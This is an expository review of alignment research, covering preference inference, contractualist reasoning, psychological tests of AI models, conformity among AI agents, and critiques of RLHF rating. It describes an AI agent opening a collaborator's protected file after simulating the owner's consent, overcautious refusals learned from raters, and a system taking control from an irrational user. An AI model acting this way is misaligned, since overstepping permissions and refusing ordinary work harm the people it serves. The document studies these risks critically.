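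In one test, an agent went to the donut store twice and took the detour to the cafe once. A learner that ignores time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts. The learner built by Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. They showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% said she prefers the cafe.

This match is weaker than it looks, because the 59% is one learner's confidence and the 54% is a share of people, and there is no particular reason for them to agree. The paper gives a margin of 7 points for the 54%, but if each person answered once, the usual 95% margin would be about 14. The true share could easily be below half. Still, the result counts against the idea that people infer what someone wants by counting their choices. If they did, hardly anyone would have said the cafe.

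The agent's walk was equally compatible with temptation, ignorance and taste, and people's explanations of it also depended on what they already knew. The 120 people who had seen her choose the cafe on earlier trips rated temptation as the best explanation for her later behaviour. Another 71 people, who saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, more often suggested alternatives, such as that she didn't know a closer store was open or that she liked the second donut store better.

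### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity is general. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. Her policy π specifies what she would do in every situation. Even a learner that knows π perfectly has to find a *p* and an *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

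Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The person who planned to wait and then took the 5 could therefore want almost anything.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
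| The 10 | She plans well, then gives in to temptation | Help her keep to the plan |
| The 5 | She plans badly, then corrects herself in time | Leave her free to change her mind |
| Nothing in particular | By reflex | Leave her alone |
| As little as possible | She acts against her own wishes every time | Take both rewards away |

Every row predicts the same actions, so watching her for longer can't rule any of them out. Asking her doesn't settle this either, because her answer is also behaviour, and the same biases may have shaped it.

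The usual way to choose between explanations is Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reflex explanation is about as short as possible, because it needs only a description of what she does, which every other explanation must also contain. The explanation in the last row is hardly longer than the one in the first, since it reverses both what she wants and how she pursues it, and the two reversals cancel out.

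A sensible account of a person's biases needs much more detail than an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay. The shift is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include such differences. They therefore argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. The result also depends on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has managed to define.

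No reasonable observer would choose the last row. People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and a learner needs some of them too.

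### Assumptions that cognitive science can supply

One candidate is resource rationality, the theory that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building it into the learner. This would make the last row of the table implausible, because someone who wanted as little as possible could refuse both rewards without any planning. The theory also gives a reason to trust some choices more than others. If she thought carefully and planned to wait, but then took the 5 on impulse, the plan should count for more.

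Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this idea and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected to explaining biases as good strategies for the world in which humans evolved, because this assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for. The second objection matters less for a theory that refers only to limited time and attention, but the first still applies.

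Another approach is to study how people reach a choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob, who is betting with great confidence. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her call fits either motive, but an observer who knew how she judged her chances could tell which one she had. Psychologists can't observe such reasoning directly, but response times and eye movements give them some clues.

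Cognitive scientists can also find out which assumptions people share, as Evans and colleagues began to do with their lunch-trip scenarios. These assumptions may vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

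Such research could show that most people side with the plan to wait, but not that they are right to. Deciding whether a person's plan or her later choice should count as what she wants is partly a value judgement. The learner will act on whichever assumption its developer makes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system built to serve an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control away from her.

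### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude, more radically, that preferences are the wrong target for any AI system with a broad role. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and do so differently in different situations.

They propose a three-step model of decisions called "Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide". The user with the short story would first evaluate each answer separately for honesty and for kindness. She would then commensurate these values by weighing them on a common scale. Honesty might count for more if she is about to submit the story, and kindness if she writes only for pleasure. Finally, she would decide. Preference data record only the decision, so a reward model trained on both situations without information distinguishing them could learn a compromise that suits neither.

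Sometimes people can't complete the second step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good. If they were equally good, adding $100 to one should decide the matter, and it probably wouldn't. Utilities can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A model could instead keep a separate score for each value and leave some pairs of options unranked.

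Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning AI systems with the norms of their roles. A general-purpose chatbot should meet the ideal of a good assistant, and the people affected should agree on what that involves, for instance through direct consultation with communities. The researchers suggest that a good assistant admits when it doesn't know which of two hard options is better. It also respects the values behind a request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. Such an assistant could remind the impatient person of her plan and leave the choice to her, without first working out which of her preferences is real.

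The paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues relies on research about how preferences change, arguments from decision theory and an observation about current practice, and contains no experiment. The observation is that companies generally ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore say that RLHF already trains models towards norms, although its developers describe the target as preferences.

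This is a fair description of what companies ask. But raters may not be answering that question, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment rated flattering answers higher in quality. Developers also have to learn a norm from people's judgements, and the proof about planners and rewards applies to those judgements too. If raters call flattering answers helpful, developers can't tell from the data whether the raters are wrong about helpfulness or whether being helpful includes some flattery. The proposal changes the question put to raters, but their judgements can still differ from the right answer.

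Changing the question raters are asked may still be worthwhile. An experimenter could ask half the raters which answer they prefer and the other half which answer a good editor would give. If the second group chose the frank answer more often, the distinction would be useful in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their paper as a research agenda and say its arguments are brief and not decisive.

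### Simulated agreements

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific account of where norms come from. Contractualism is the view that people with different values can find out what to do by asking what they would all agree to under fair conditions. Real negotiation is too slow for most decisions. Levine and colleagues draw on evidence that people use shortcuts to approximate the agreement that negotiation would produce, and propose that AI systems do the same.

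The shortcuts differ in how much of the negotiation they skip and in how many cases they settle at once.

| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | One party simulates the negotiation | One party reuses an earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single case | Everyone affected meets | Virtual bargaining: what would they agree to here? | Precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A public health body sets priorities | Working out what weights an action implies | Standard weights, such as equal ones |
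| A rule | A legislature debates | Universalization: what if everyone did this? | An existing rule |

An AI system should choose the mechanism *m* that gives the highest expected value of

∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the mechanism reaches, Δ*u*ᵢ is how much person *i* gains from it compared with no cooperation, and *C* measures the computing, time and consultation the mechanism uses. The sign ∏ multiplies the gains, which favours arrangements in which everyone gains something. For example, gains of 9 and 0 give a product of 0, while gains of 2 and 2 give 4.

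Suppose an AI agent needs a protected file whose owner, a collaborator on the same project, can't be reached. To use invented numbers, following the rule against opening other people's files gives each side a gain of 1, for a product of 1. Subtracting 0.1 for the effort of applying the rule leaves a net value of 0.9. If the project will fail without the file, the agent might find by simulating a negotiation that the owner would agree to let it open the file, with gains of 3 and 2, for a product of 6. Subtracting 2 for the effort of simulating leaves 4, so the simulation is worthwhile. In an ordinary case, the simulation would only confirm the rule, and the net value would be 1 − 2 = −1. But the agent has to guess which kind of case it is in before it runs the simulation.

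The formula's result also depends on the units of utility. If a simulation raised the product from 1 to only 2, the rule would score 0.9 and the simulation 0. Doubling the numbers used for both people's utilities would multiply each product by four but leave the amounts subtracted for computing unchanged, so the simulation would then score 6 and the rule 3.9. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one of several possible versions, but anyone who used it would have to decide how much computing a unit of someone's welfare is worth.

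They tested a simpler version of the idea by giving different instructions to four existing models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed the instructions on 130 stories in which a stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. In the hard stories, Hank would get more than $1 million for minor damage, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. In the easy ones, he would get less than $20 for something like breaking all the windows. The main test had 240 cases about AI agents, half easy and half hard, including one much like the protected file.

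One set of instructions told the model to apply simple rules, another to simulate a negotiation, and a third to choose between the two. A fourth asked only for a yes or no. Models did almost perfectly on the easy cases under all four. On the hard ones, applying rules took little text but often gave the wrong answer, while simulation was nearly always right but took the most text. Models that chose their own method came in between on both accuracy and amount of text. The benefit of letting a model choose was clearest for o4-mini, the smallest of the four models.

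An answer counted as right if it matched the one set by Levine and colleagues, who asked what would benefit everyone. The instructions for simulating a negotiation also told the model to look for what would benefit everyone and to disregard other moral ideas. The high scores show that models can follow these instructions, but they can't show that contractualism gives morally right answers. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and to keep it in every easy one, so a model could get a perfect score by checking only whether the damage was small and the benefit large. Mixed cases, labelled by people who didn't know the theory, would make a better test.

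The proposal also carries a practical risk, because an agent that simulates a negotiation plays every part, and the owner of the file never gets to object. The instructions reserve simulation for unusual cases with moderate or high stakes, where a mistake does the most damage. It is also easier for an owner to check whether an agent followed a rule than whether it guessed her wishes correctly. Real negotiation is one of the mechanisms in the table, and Levine and colleagues consider it especially important for new situations that involve many people. But the tested instructions didn't include the option of waiting to ask the owner.

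### Effect on deployed models

There is no public evidence that any of these proposals has changed how a company trains a deployed model. Levine and colleagues changed only the instructions given to finished models, and list training methods as future work. In their workshop proposal, Voudouris and colleagues cite both alternatives but still call their field's influence limited. Companies don't publish everything they do, so some influence may have gone unreported. Five of the contractualism paper's twelve authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so the idea has at least one route into a company.

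Some existing training methods resemble the proposals. In constitutional AI, described earlier, an AI evaluator applies written rules. In deliberative alignment, developers train a model to reason about written policies before it answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count constitutional AI as a step towards training on norms, but it dates from 2022, before either paper, so it can't have resulted from them.

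Some people may want AI systems that reason more like people. Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans to compare an AI that reasons as a thoughtful person would with equally accurate ones that reason in an unfamiliar way or can't explain themselves. A clear majority preferred the humanlike AI in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas and medical allocation. However, the products were imaginary, and real alternatives are rarely equally accurate.

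Scale is probably a larger obstacle. Evans and colleagues could consider every combination of coarsely graded wants, beliefs and biases because their agents lived on a small grid with a few places to eat. Nobody seems to have a comparable method for millions of judgements about open-ended text. The noisy-rational model needs only a score for each answer, and developers can fit it to any set of comparisons without knowing whether the raters were tired, tempted or misinformed.

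## Psychological tests applied to AI models

Psychologists can study both trained AI models and the people who rate their answers. In machine psychology, researchers give models the kinds of tasks that psychologists give people, and infer the models' tendencies from the responses. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, distinguish this from benchmarking, which mainly compares models' performance, and from research that looks inside a neural network. Researchers need only a model's inputs and outputs for machine psychology, so they can study commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

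A psychologist changes one factor at a time. To test whether a chatbot flatters its users, she could submit the same short story 200 times, saying in half the prompts that the user wrote it and in the other half that a stranger did. If the chatbot is reliably kinder about the user's story, the stated authorship must be the reason, because nothing else differed. Asking the chatbot whether it flatters people would be less useful. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that such self-reports change easily with the prompt. They prefer experiments in which a model with a given tendency should respond differently from a model without it.

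### Judging character from faces

People readily judge strangers' character by their faces, although these judgements have little or no basis in fact. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) tested whether AI models do the same. The study used computer-generated faces from earlier research, in which psychologists had worked out from people's ratings which features make a face look competent, then altered a set of base faces to have more or less of these features. Lehr and colleagues used 30 pairs of faces, three for each of ten base faces, with the two versions in a pair differing by 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations.

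GPT-4o judged each pair of faces 20 times. It was asked to choose the more competent person in ten trials and the more incompetent person in the other ten. Each face came first half the time. A model that always chose the first face, or always chose the same face in a pair whatever the question, would therefore agree with human ratings in exactly half the trials.

GPT-4o agreed with the human ratings in 87.8% of the 600 trials. Agreement was 98% for the most different pairs and 70% for the most similar, as one would expect if the model was responding to the features that varied. Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which person to hire as a university president, whose startup to fund, and who should manage a retirement portfolio. They then repeated both experiments with three newer models.

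| Model | Chose the expected face as more (or less) competent | Chose the competent-looking person for the job or money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

Lehr and colleagues suggest that companies have trained models to avoid certain biases, such as race and gender stereotypes, without making them fair in general. This is plausible, and a benchmark that covered only race and gender would have missed the problem. But the prompts asked for a choice between two faces, so the experiments can't show how often a model would bring up a candidate's face unprompted.

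The model might also have learned the right answers from published studies of these faces. Lehr and colleagues found that ChatGPT couldn't identify the faces or their source, but this is weak evidence, since a model can learn from a picture it can't identify. Their better check used photographs of ten rhesus macaques, five of which people had rated as nice and five as mean. GPT-4o chose the monkey rated as nice as more trustworthy in 66% of 150 trials. However, each photograph appeared in 30 trials, so one unusual photograph could have shifted the result substantially.

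GPT-4o may even be more biased than people. Lehr and colleagues estimate from people's ratings of single faces that people would choose the expected face only about 63% of the time. They rightly call this a demonstration and not a precise comparison. People who saw two very different faces side by side would probably choose the expected face more often, and giving them the same task would show whether GPT-4o is more biased.

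### Conformity in groups of AI agents

Testing models one at a time may miss problems that appear only in groups. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) draws on social psychology to argue that agents can become misaligned as a group, for example by conforming too much. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

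One study simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on the same model. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions under made-up names, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and wasn't told which opinion it had held before.

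For almost all models and opinions, this formula closely matched the probability that an agent picks the first opinion:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here *m* is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

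Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If only 5 of the 50 agents hold it, *m* is −0.8 and an agent picks it 6% of the time. This is less than the 10% who already hold it, so support shrinks further and the group stays stuck on the opinion it leans against. If *h* were 0.5, an agent would pick the first opinion 23% of the time, so support would grow and the group would recover. With β at 2, a group can get stuck only if its leaning, *h*, is weaker than about 0.27. If β is 1 or less, it can't get stuck at all.

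Groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on an opinion in one debate but not in another. From an even split, they consistently moved towards "gender self-identification" and away from "biological sex classification". When about 45 of the agents started with "biological sex classification", however, nearly every group stayed with it. On energy, the groups always returned to renewables. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

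Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect. On the gender question, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50. After the stubborn agents were removed, the group kept the opinion they had brought. The researchers report that for some pairs, a share of stubborn agents below 10% is enough.

De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" in their paper's title to describe a group that settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split. One of their pairs is "cats" and "dogs", so a group could count as misaligned for preferring dogs. They found that a group's starting point can override a model's leaning, but they did not find that groups turn against human values. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or kept it to a minimum, which probably made the agents depend more on the list.

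De Marzo and colleagues take their mathematics from the physics of magnets and the idea of conformity from social psychology. They cite Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had people judge the length of lines after actors had all given the same wrong answer. People could see the right answer for themselves, so Asch could tell when the group had changed someone's response. Most of the opinion pairs have no such answer, and the agents always see the list before choosing.

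Social psychologists also distinguish between people who conform to fit in and people who take the majority's view as evidence. AI models might follow the majority for a third reason. Hagendorff and colleagues note that models tend to repeat whichever label is most common among the examples in a prompt, so an agent that sees "dogs" 45 times may simply be continuing the pattern. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings, but all presented the list as the views of other agents or participants. A useful control would present the same list as the results of a random draw. If the agents still followed the majority, much of the effect would not be conformity.

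### Post-training and human-like behaviour

Psychological tests designed for people are easier to interpret if models respond much as people do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) examined how post-training affects this similarity. Post-training, which includes RLHF, turns a base model that has only learned to predict text into an assistant.

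Psych-201 is a collection of written transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Models are scored on how well they predict these responses, using the negative log-likelihood. This is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to what the person actually did, so a lower score means better prediction. A response to which the model gave a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one to which it gave 20% scores 1.61.

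Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. The post-trained version predicted human behavior less accurately in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. These figures are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect, so these gaps are very small. Among Qwen models that follow instructions, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

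Overconfidence in the most common response may partly explain why post-trained models predict people poorly, but it can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 63% of people pick one of two faces. A model that gives that face a probability of 63% has an average log loss of 0.66, while one that gives it 95% has a loss of 1.14, which is worse than the 0.69 for a coin toss. A model can therefore share a human bias and still predict people badly. But both models give the same face the higher probability, so they would be equally accurate. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also less accurate on tasks with a fixed set of choices.

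"Behavioral alignment" here means resemblance to people, which is different from doing what people want. Models differed most from people in reasoning and language tasks, but making fewer reasoning errors than its users may make an assistant better. The difference matters more to developers who want models to stand in for raters or experiment participants. Telling the model a participant's age, gender, nationality and similar details hardly improved its predictions of that person, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

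Further training can also make models more human-like. Centaur, a model trained on part of the same collection, predicted people's behavior better on tasks it hadn't seen, with an average effect of 0.28.

### Whether a human test works on a model

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. A psychologist using a questionnaire with a new population would first check that people answer it consistently and that the traits it measures relate to one another as expected. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, ran these checks on six base models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained models did fairly well. They answered more consistently than the base models, and higher scores for conscientiousness went with higher scores for self-control, as in people. But a model could learn this pattern from text about personality without behaving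 that way.

The next check is whether the traits a model reports predict its behavior. Han and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models five tasks adapted from psychology. In one, a model judged a moral dilemma alone and then again after a user disagreed with it, which is closer to Asch's method than the opinion lists were. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50%. The questionnaires may therefore measure something about the models other than the traits they are named after. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, at 82%, and this result needs to be replicated because it was the only one of its kind among the 12 models.

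Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score a lot but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy. An earlier paper, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), found that such instructions can change behaviour. Models told to prioritise avoiding harm donated 39% less than models told to prioritise loyalty. A developer who gives a chatbot a personality should therefore test the behaviour she cares about.

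Experiments designed for people can also mean something different when run on a model. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* repeated studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project in psychology, with GPT-3.5. Six of the studies couldn't be analysed because the model gave nearly the same answer every time, as though a question of opinion had a correct answer. In another study, people's answers to two questions were positively correlated, but the model's were negatively correlated. Researchers would catch both problems by checking the spread of answers and the correlations between them, as well as the averages.

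Test items may also be in the training data. Hagendorff and colleagues report that human-like reasoning biases were common in older models and had largely disappeared from newer ones. The newer models may reason better, or their training data may have included articles explaining the famous puzzles. To tell which, a psychologist would write new puzzles with the same structure but different details and compare the scores. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) generated 30,000 tests for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which makes memorised answers less likely.

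One drawback of new test items is that there are no human answers to compare with the models' answers. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested models on the exact dilemmas that people had answered, some from published studies and some from studies still under review. If the models had resembled people only on the published dilemmas, memorization would be a likely explanation, so comparing results on the two sets would be an easy way to check for it.

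Wording can matter more for models than for people. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' answers. It concludes that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up. Suppose a model chooses to swerve 80% of the time when that option comes first and 40% when it comes second. A researcher who always lists it first will report 80%, while one who uses both orders equally often will report 60% and notice that order affects the answer.

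Even a carefully designed human test may lack a control that models need. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. The first study in the preprint used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models favoured inaction even more than people do. Unlike people's answers, the models' advice also depended on whether a choice required a "yes" or a "no". A psychologist who had tested her questions only on people would have had no reason to control for this.

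The usual remedy is to treat wordings as a sample, much as psychologists treat participants, and report how much the result varies between them. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, used five wordings. Agents followed the majority under all five, but changing the wording could move some opinion pairs into or out of the range where a group gets stuck.

### Human concepts and unhuman systems

Some researchers object to using psychological terms for AI models at all. A neural network and a brain may produce responses through quite different mechanisms, and Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "personality" can give the public false expectations. Han and colleagues' results support the objection, since people might expect an "agreeable" model to be more sycophantic, and it was not.

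A controlled experiment doesn't have to assume a human mind, just as zoologists experiment on animals without supposing that they think like us. GPT-5 recommended the competent-looking candidate in 97% of trials, and the other candidate loses the job regardless of what happened inside the model. Lehr and colleagues also make a claim about the inside of a model when they say that GPT-4o has "deeply encoded" what makes a face look trustworthy. Its choices between monkeys are only indirect evidence for that claim.

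Hagendorff and colleagues also defend applying mental terms to models. They argue that these terms don't correspond to specific patterns of brain activity in people either, and that we use them because they help explain behaviour. This defence justifies a term only to the extent that the term helps predict behaviour. A preference for competent-looking faces predicted which candidate a model would hire, so that term is useful. "Agreeable" predicted little in most models, and "conformity" has yet to pass the random-draw control.

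## Field studies and critiques from science and technology studies

STS researchers mostly study events that happen once, such as a company deciding what its raters should count as harmful, so they can't repeat a test hundreds of times and count the responses, as a psychologist can. They combine fieldwork, interviews and documents, often to trace how a category got its meaning.

Suppose an STS researcher spends three months in an office where people rate chatbot answers. The written instructions put accuracy first, but she sees a supervisor reprimand slow raters, and several raters tell her privately that they skip fact-checking to keep up. None of these sources would be enough alone, since instructions only describe what managers want and raters may exaggerate. Together, they are good evidence that people in this office skip checks because they have to work fast. She would need a survey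 to find out how common this is in other offices, and an experiment to measure how much a reward model would improve if the supervisor allowed more time.

A field researcher's own views can also affect what she notices. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues describe a common view in STS that no technology is a neutral tool, because particular social, political and economic forces produce it. A researcher who expects to find such forces will probably find some. She will learn more by asking which decision mattered and what would have happened if someone had decided differently. Having several people analyse the same notes separately also helps.

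### How a company makes the label "harmless"

There seems to be no published field study of the people who rate answers for a leading AI company's alignment team. The closest work is *Desired behaviors* (Schwerzmann and Campolo, 2025), which uses AI companies' research papers to follow the idea of desirable behaviour from a list of values to the ratings and the trained model. Company papers like these can show who had the power to decide, but not what the raters were thinking.

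When a parent asks a chatbot which cleaning products she must never mix, the chatbot could name bleach and ammonia and explain the danger, or politely decline to discuss dangerous chemicals. Several groups of people help decide which of these answers counts as harmless.

**Researchers write the criteria for alignment.** In 2021, Amanda Askell, a co-author of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, and her colleagues at Anthropic chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as their aims, partly because the words were simple and memorable. They wrote that a harmless system should not be offensive or discriminatory and should politely refuse problematic requests. They also conceded that the criteria were somewhat subjective, and said that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how they define alignment. Both answers about cleaning products could meet these criteria. OpenAI and DeepMind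 later adopted similar lists.

**Researchers also choose the raters and write the questions.** For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the researchers selected raters for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, not for agreeing with anyone, and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd".

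OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, after screening candidates for their ability to spot sensitive content. Schwerzmann and Campolo infer that the contractors also had to share the researchers' judgements. The contractors scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected class, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The form therefore included a commercial standard, suitability for a customer assistant, alongside moral ones. DeepMind's researchers asked about specific rules, including one against giving financial advice.

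Raters may not pick the answer they think is best. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) cite Miceli and Posada's research on data workers to argue that raters have an incentive to choose what they expect their employers to want. The employers are mostly American, or at least Western, and the work is often insecure and badly paid. A rater who thinks the company fears bad publicity could reasonably choose the response that refuses the request. Some raters may hand the task to a chatbot, and the company then records a model's preference as a human one.

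Conscientious raters may still lack the information they need to label text correctly. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's raters received about an hour of training and were paid for their time instead of per item, so they had less reason to rush. But their instructions did not prompt them to consider a writer's race or dialect. The researchers acknowledged that some raters might therefore not know that African Americans reclaim certain offensive terms and use them safely. A rater who marks such a use as toxic has followed the instructions but given the wrong label. DeepMind used these ratings to evaluate models, but the same mistake could enter preference data.

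**The company decides which ratings to keep, and so helps decide what counts as harmful.** In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and removed the raters who answered most inconsistently. This reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some verdicts would flip even if a company dropped raters at random, because a few raters can change a close vote. But the inconsistency was also skewed in a particular direction, and removing these raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

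If most of the remaining ratings favour the refusal, the chatbot learns to refuse, whether the raters were worried about poisoning or about their jobs. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give the example of an overcautious system that won't explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

More consistent raters would not necessarily solve this. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers labelled the human values in 6,501 preferences from an Anthropic dataset. In a trial on 200 of these preferences, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This shows that people can apply a list of values consistently once they have learned it, but the list could still be wrong.

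Schwerzmann and Campolo conclude that alignment presents the political question of who may decide which behaviour is desirable as a technical one. The documents they studied support part of this, since company researchers chose the criteria, the raters and the questions. But the documents can't show that a public process would have produced a better chatbot. Most of the papers on rating date from 2021 and 2022, and companies may have changed their methods since.

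### Abstraction traps

Programmers rely on abstraction, which means hiding every detail a task doesn't need. In 2019, Selbst and colleagues described five "traps" that people can fall into when they use abstraction on social problems. Researchers originally applied this list to fairness in machine learning, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) and *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) both use it. The examples below apply it to the chatbot.

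| Trap | The mistake | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that has to be fair or safe | Rating answers without considering who will read them |
| Portability | Moving a solution to a setting it was not designed for | Applying a customer-service standard in a hospital |
| Formalism | Taking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a social idea | Treating the reward model's score as harmlessness itself |
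| Ripple effect | Overlooking how people change their behaviour in response | Parents stop reading warning labels because they can ask the chatbot |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best solution involves technology | Improving the chatbot's warning when childproof caps would do more |

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) applies the framing trap to the common assumption that a fairer algorithm must be less accurate. Suppose a model learns from employers who, like those in the resume experiment described earlier, favour applicants with White-sounding names. If its developers make it treat all names alike, its accuracy falls, but only because "accuracy" here means agreement with those employers. Once the frame includes how the employers made their decisions, it is unclear whether the model has lost anything of value.

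Every model leaves something out, so a critic has to show that the omission changes the result, as it does in the hiring example. Selbst and colleagues don't reject abstraction. According to *The Fairness Field Guide*, they want computer scientists to become more comfortable with the tension between its uses and its dangers, even when they can't resolve it. The list of traps is probably most useful to a team that is still deciding what to build, though it doesn't show how often each trap occurs or which one to worry about most.

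### Accidents and the people around the system

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, sorted possible accidents by which part of the technical design had gone wrong. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the problems it described with real cases, all from before ChatGPT.

**Safe exploration** means letting a system learn without causing harm along the way. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved, but rarely did. According to Raji and Dobbe, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's inadequate safety culture.

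They compare this with a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The car's system did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden it at any time, a property that AI researchers call safe interruptibility, but he was not ready to act. Investigators listed overreliance on automation among the causes, a long-standing problem when people have to monitor a machine that usually works.

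**Negative side effects** are harms that a system causes while pursuing its goal. Netflix ran a public contest to improve its film recommendations, and subscribers sued the company for exposing private records. Raji and Dobbe use the case to question the assumption that designers mean well and fail to foresee the harm. Netflix stood to gain from the contest while its subscribers bore the risk. They could sue because US law gives video records unusually strong protection. A researcher can add a penalty for side effects to a system's objective, but the penalty helps only if the company chooses to count the harm.

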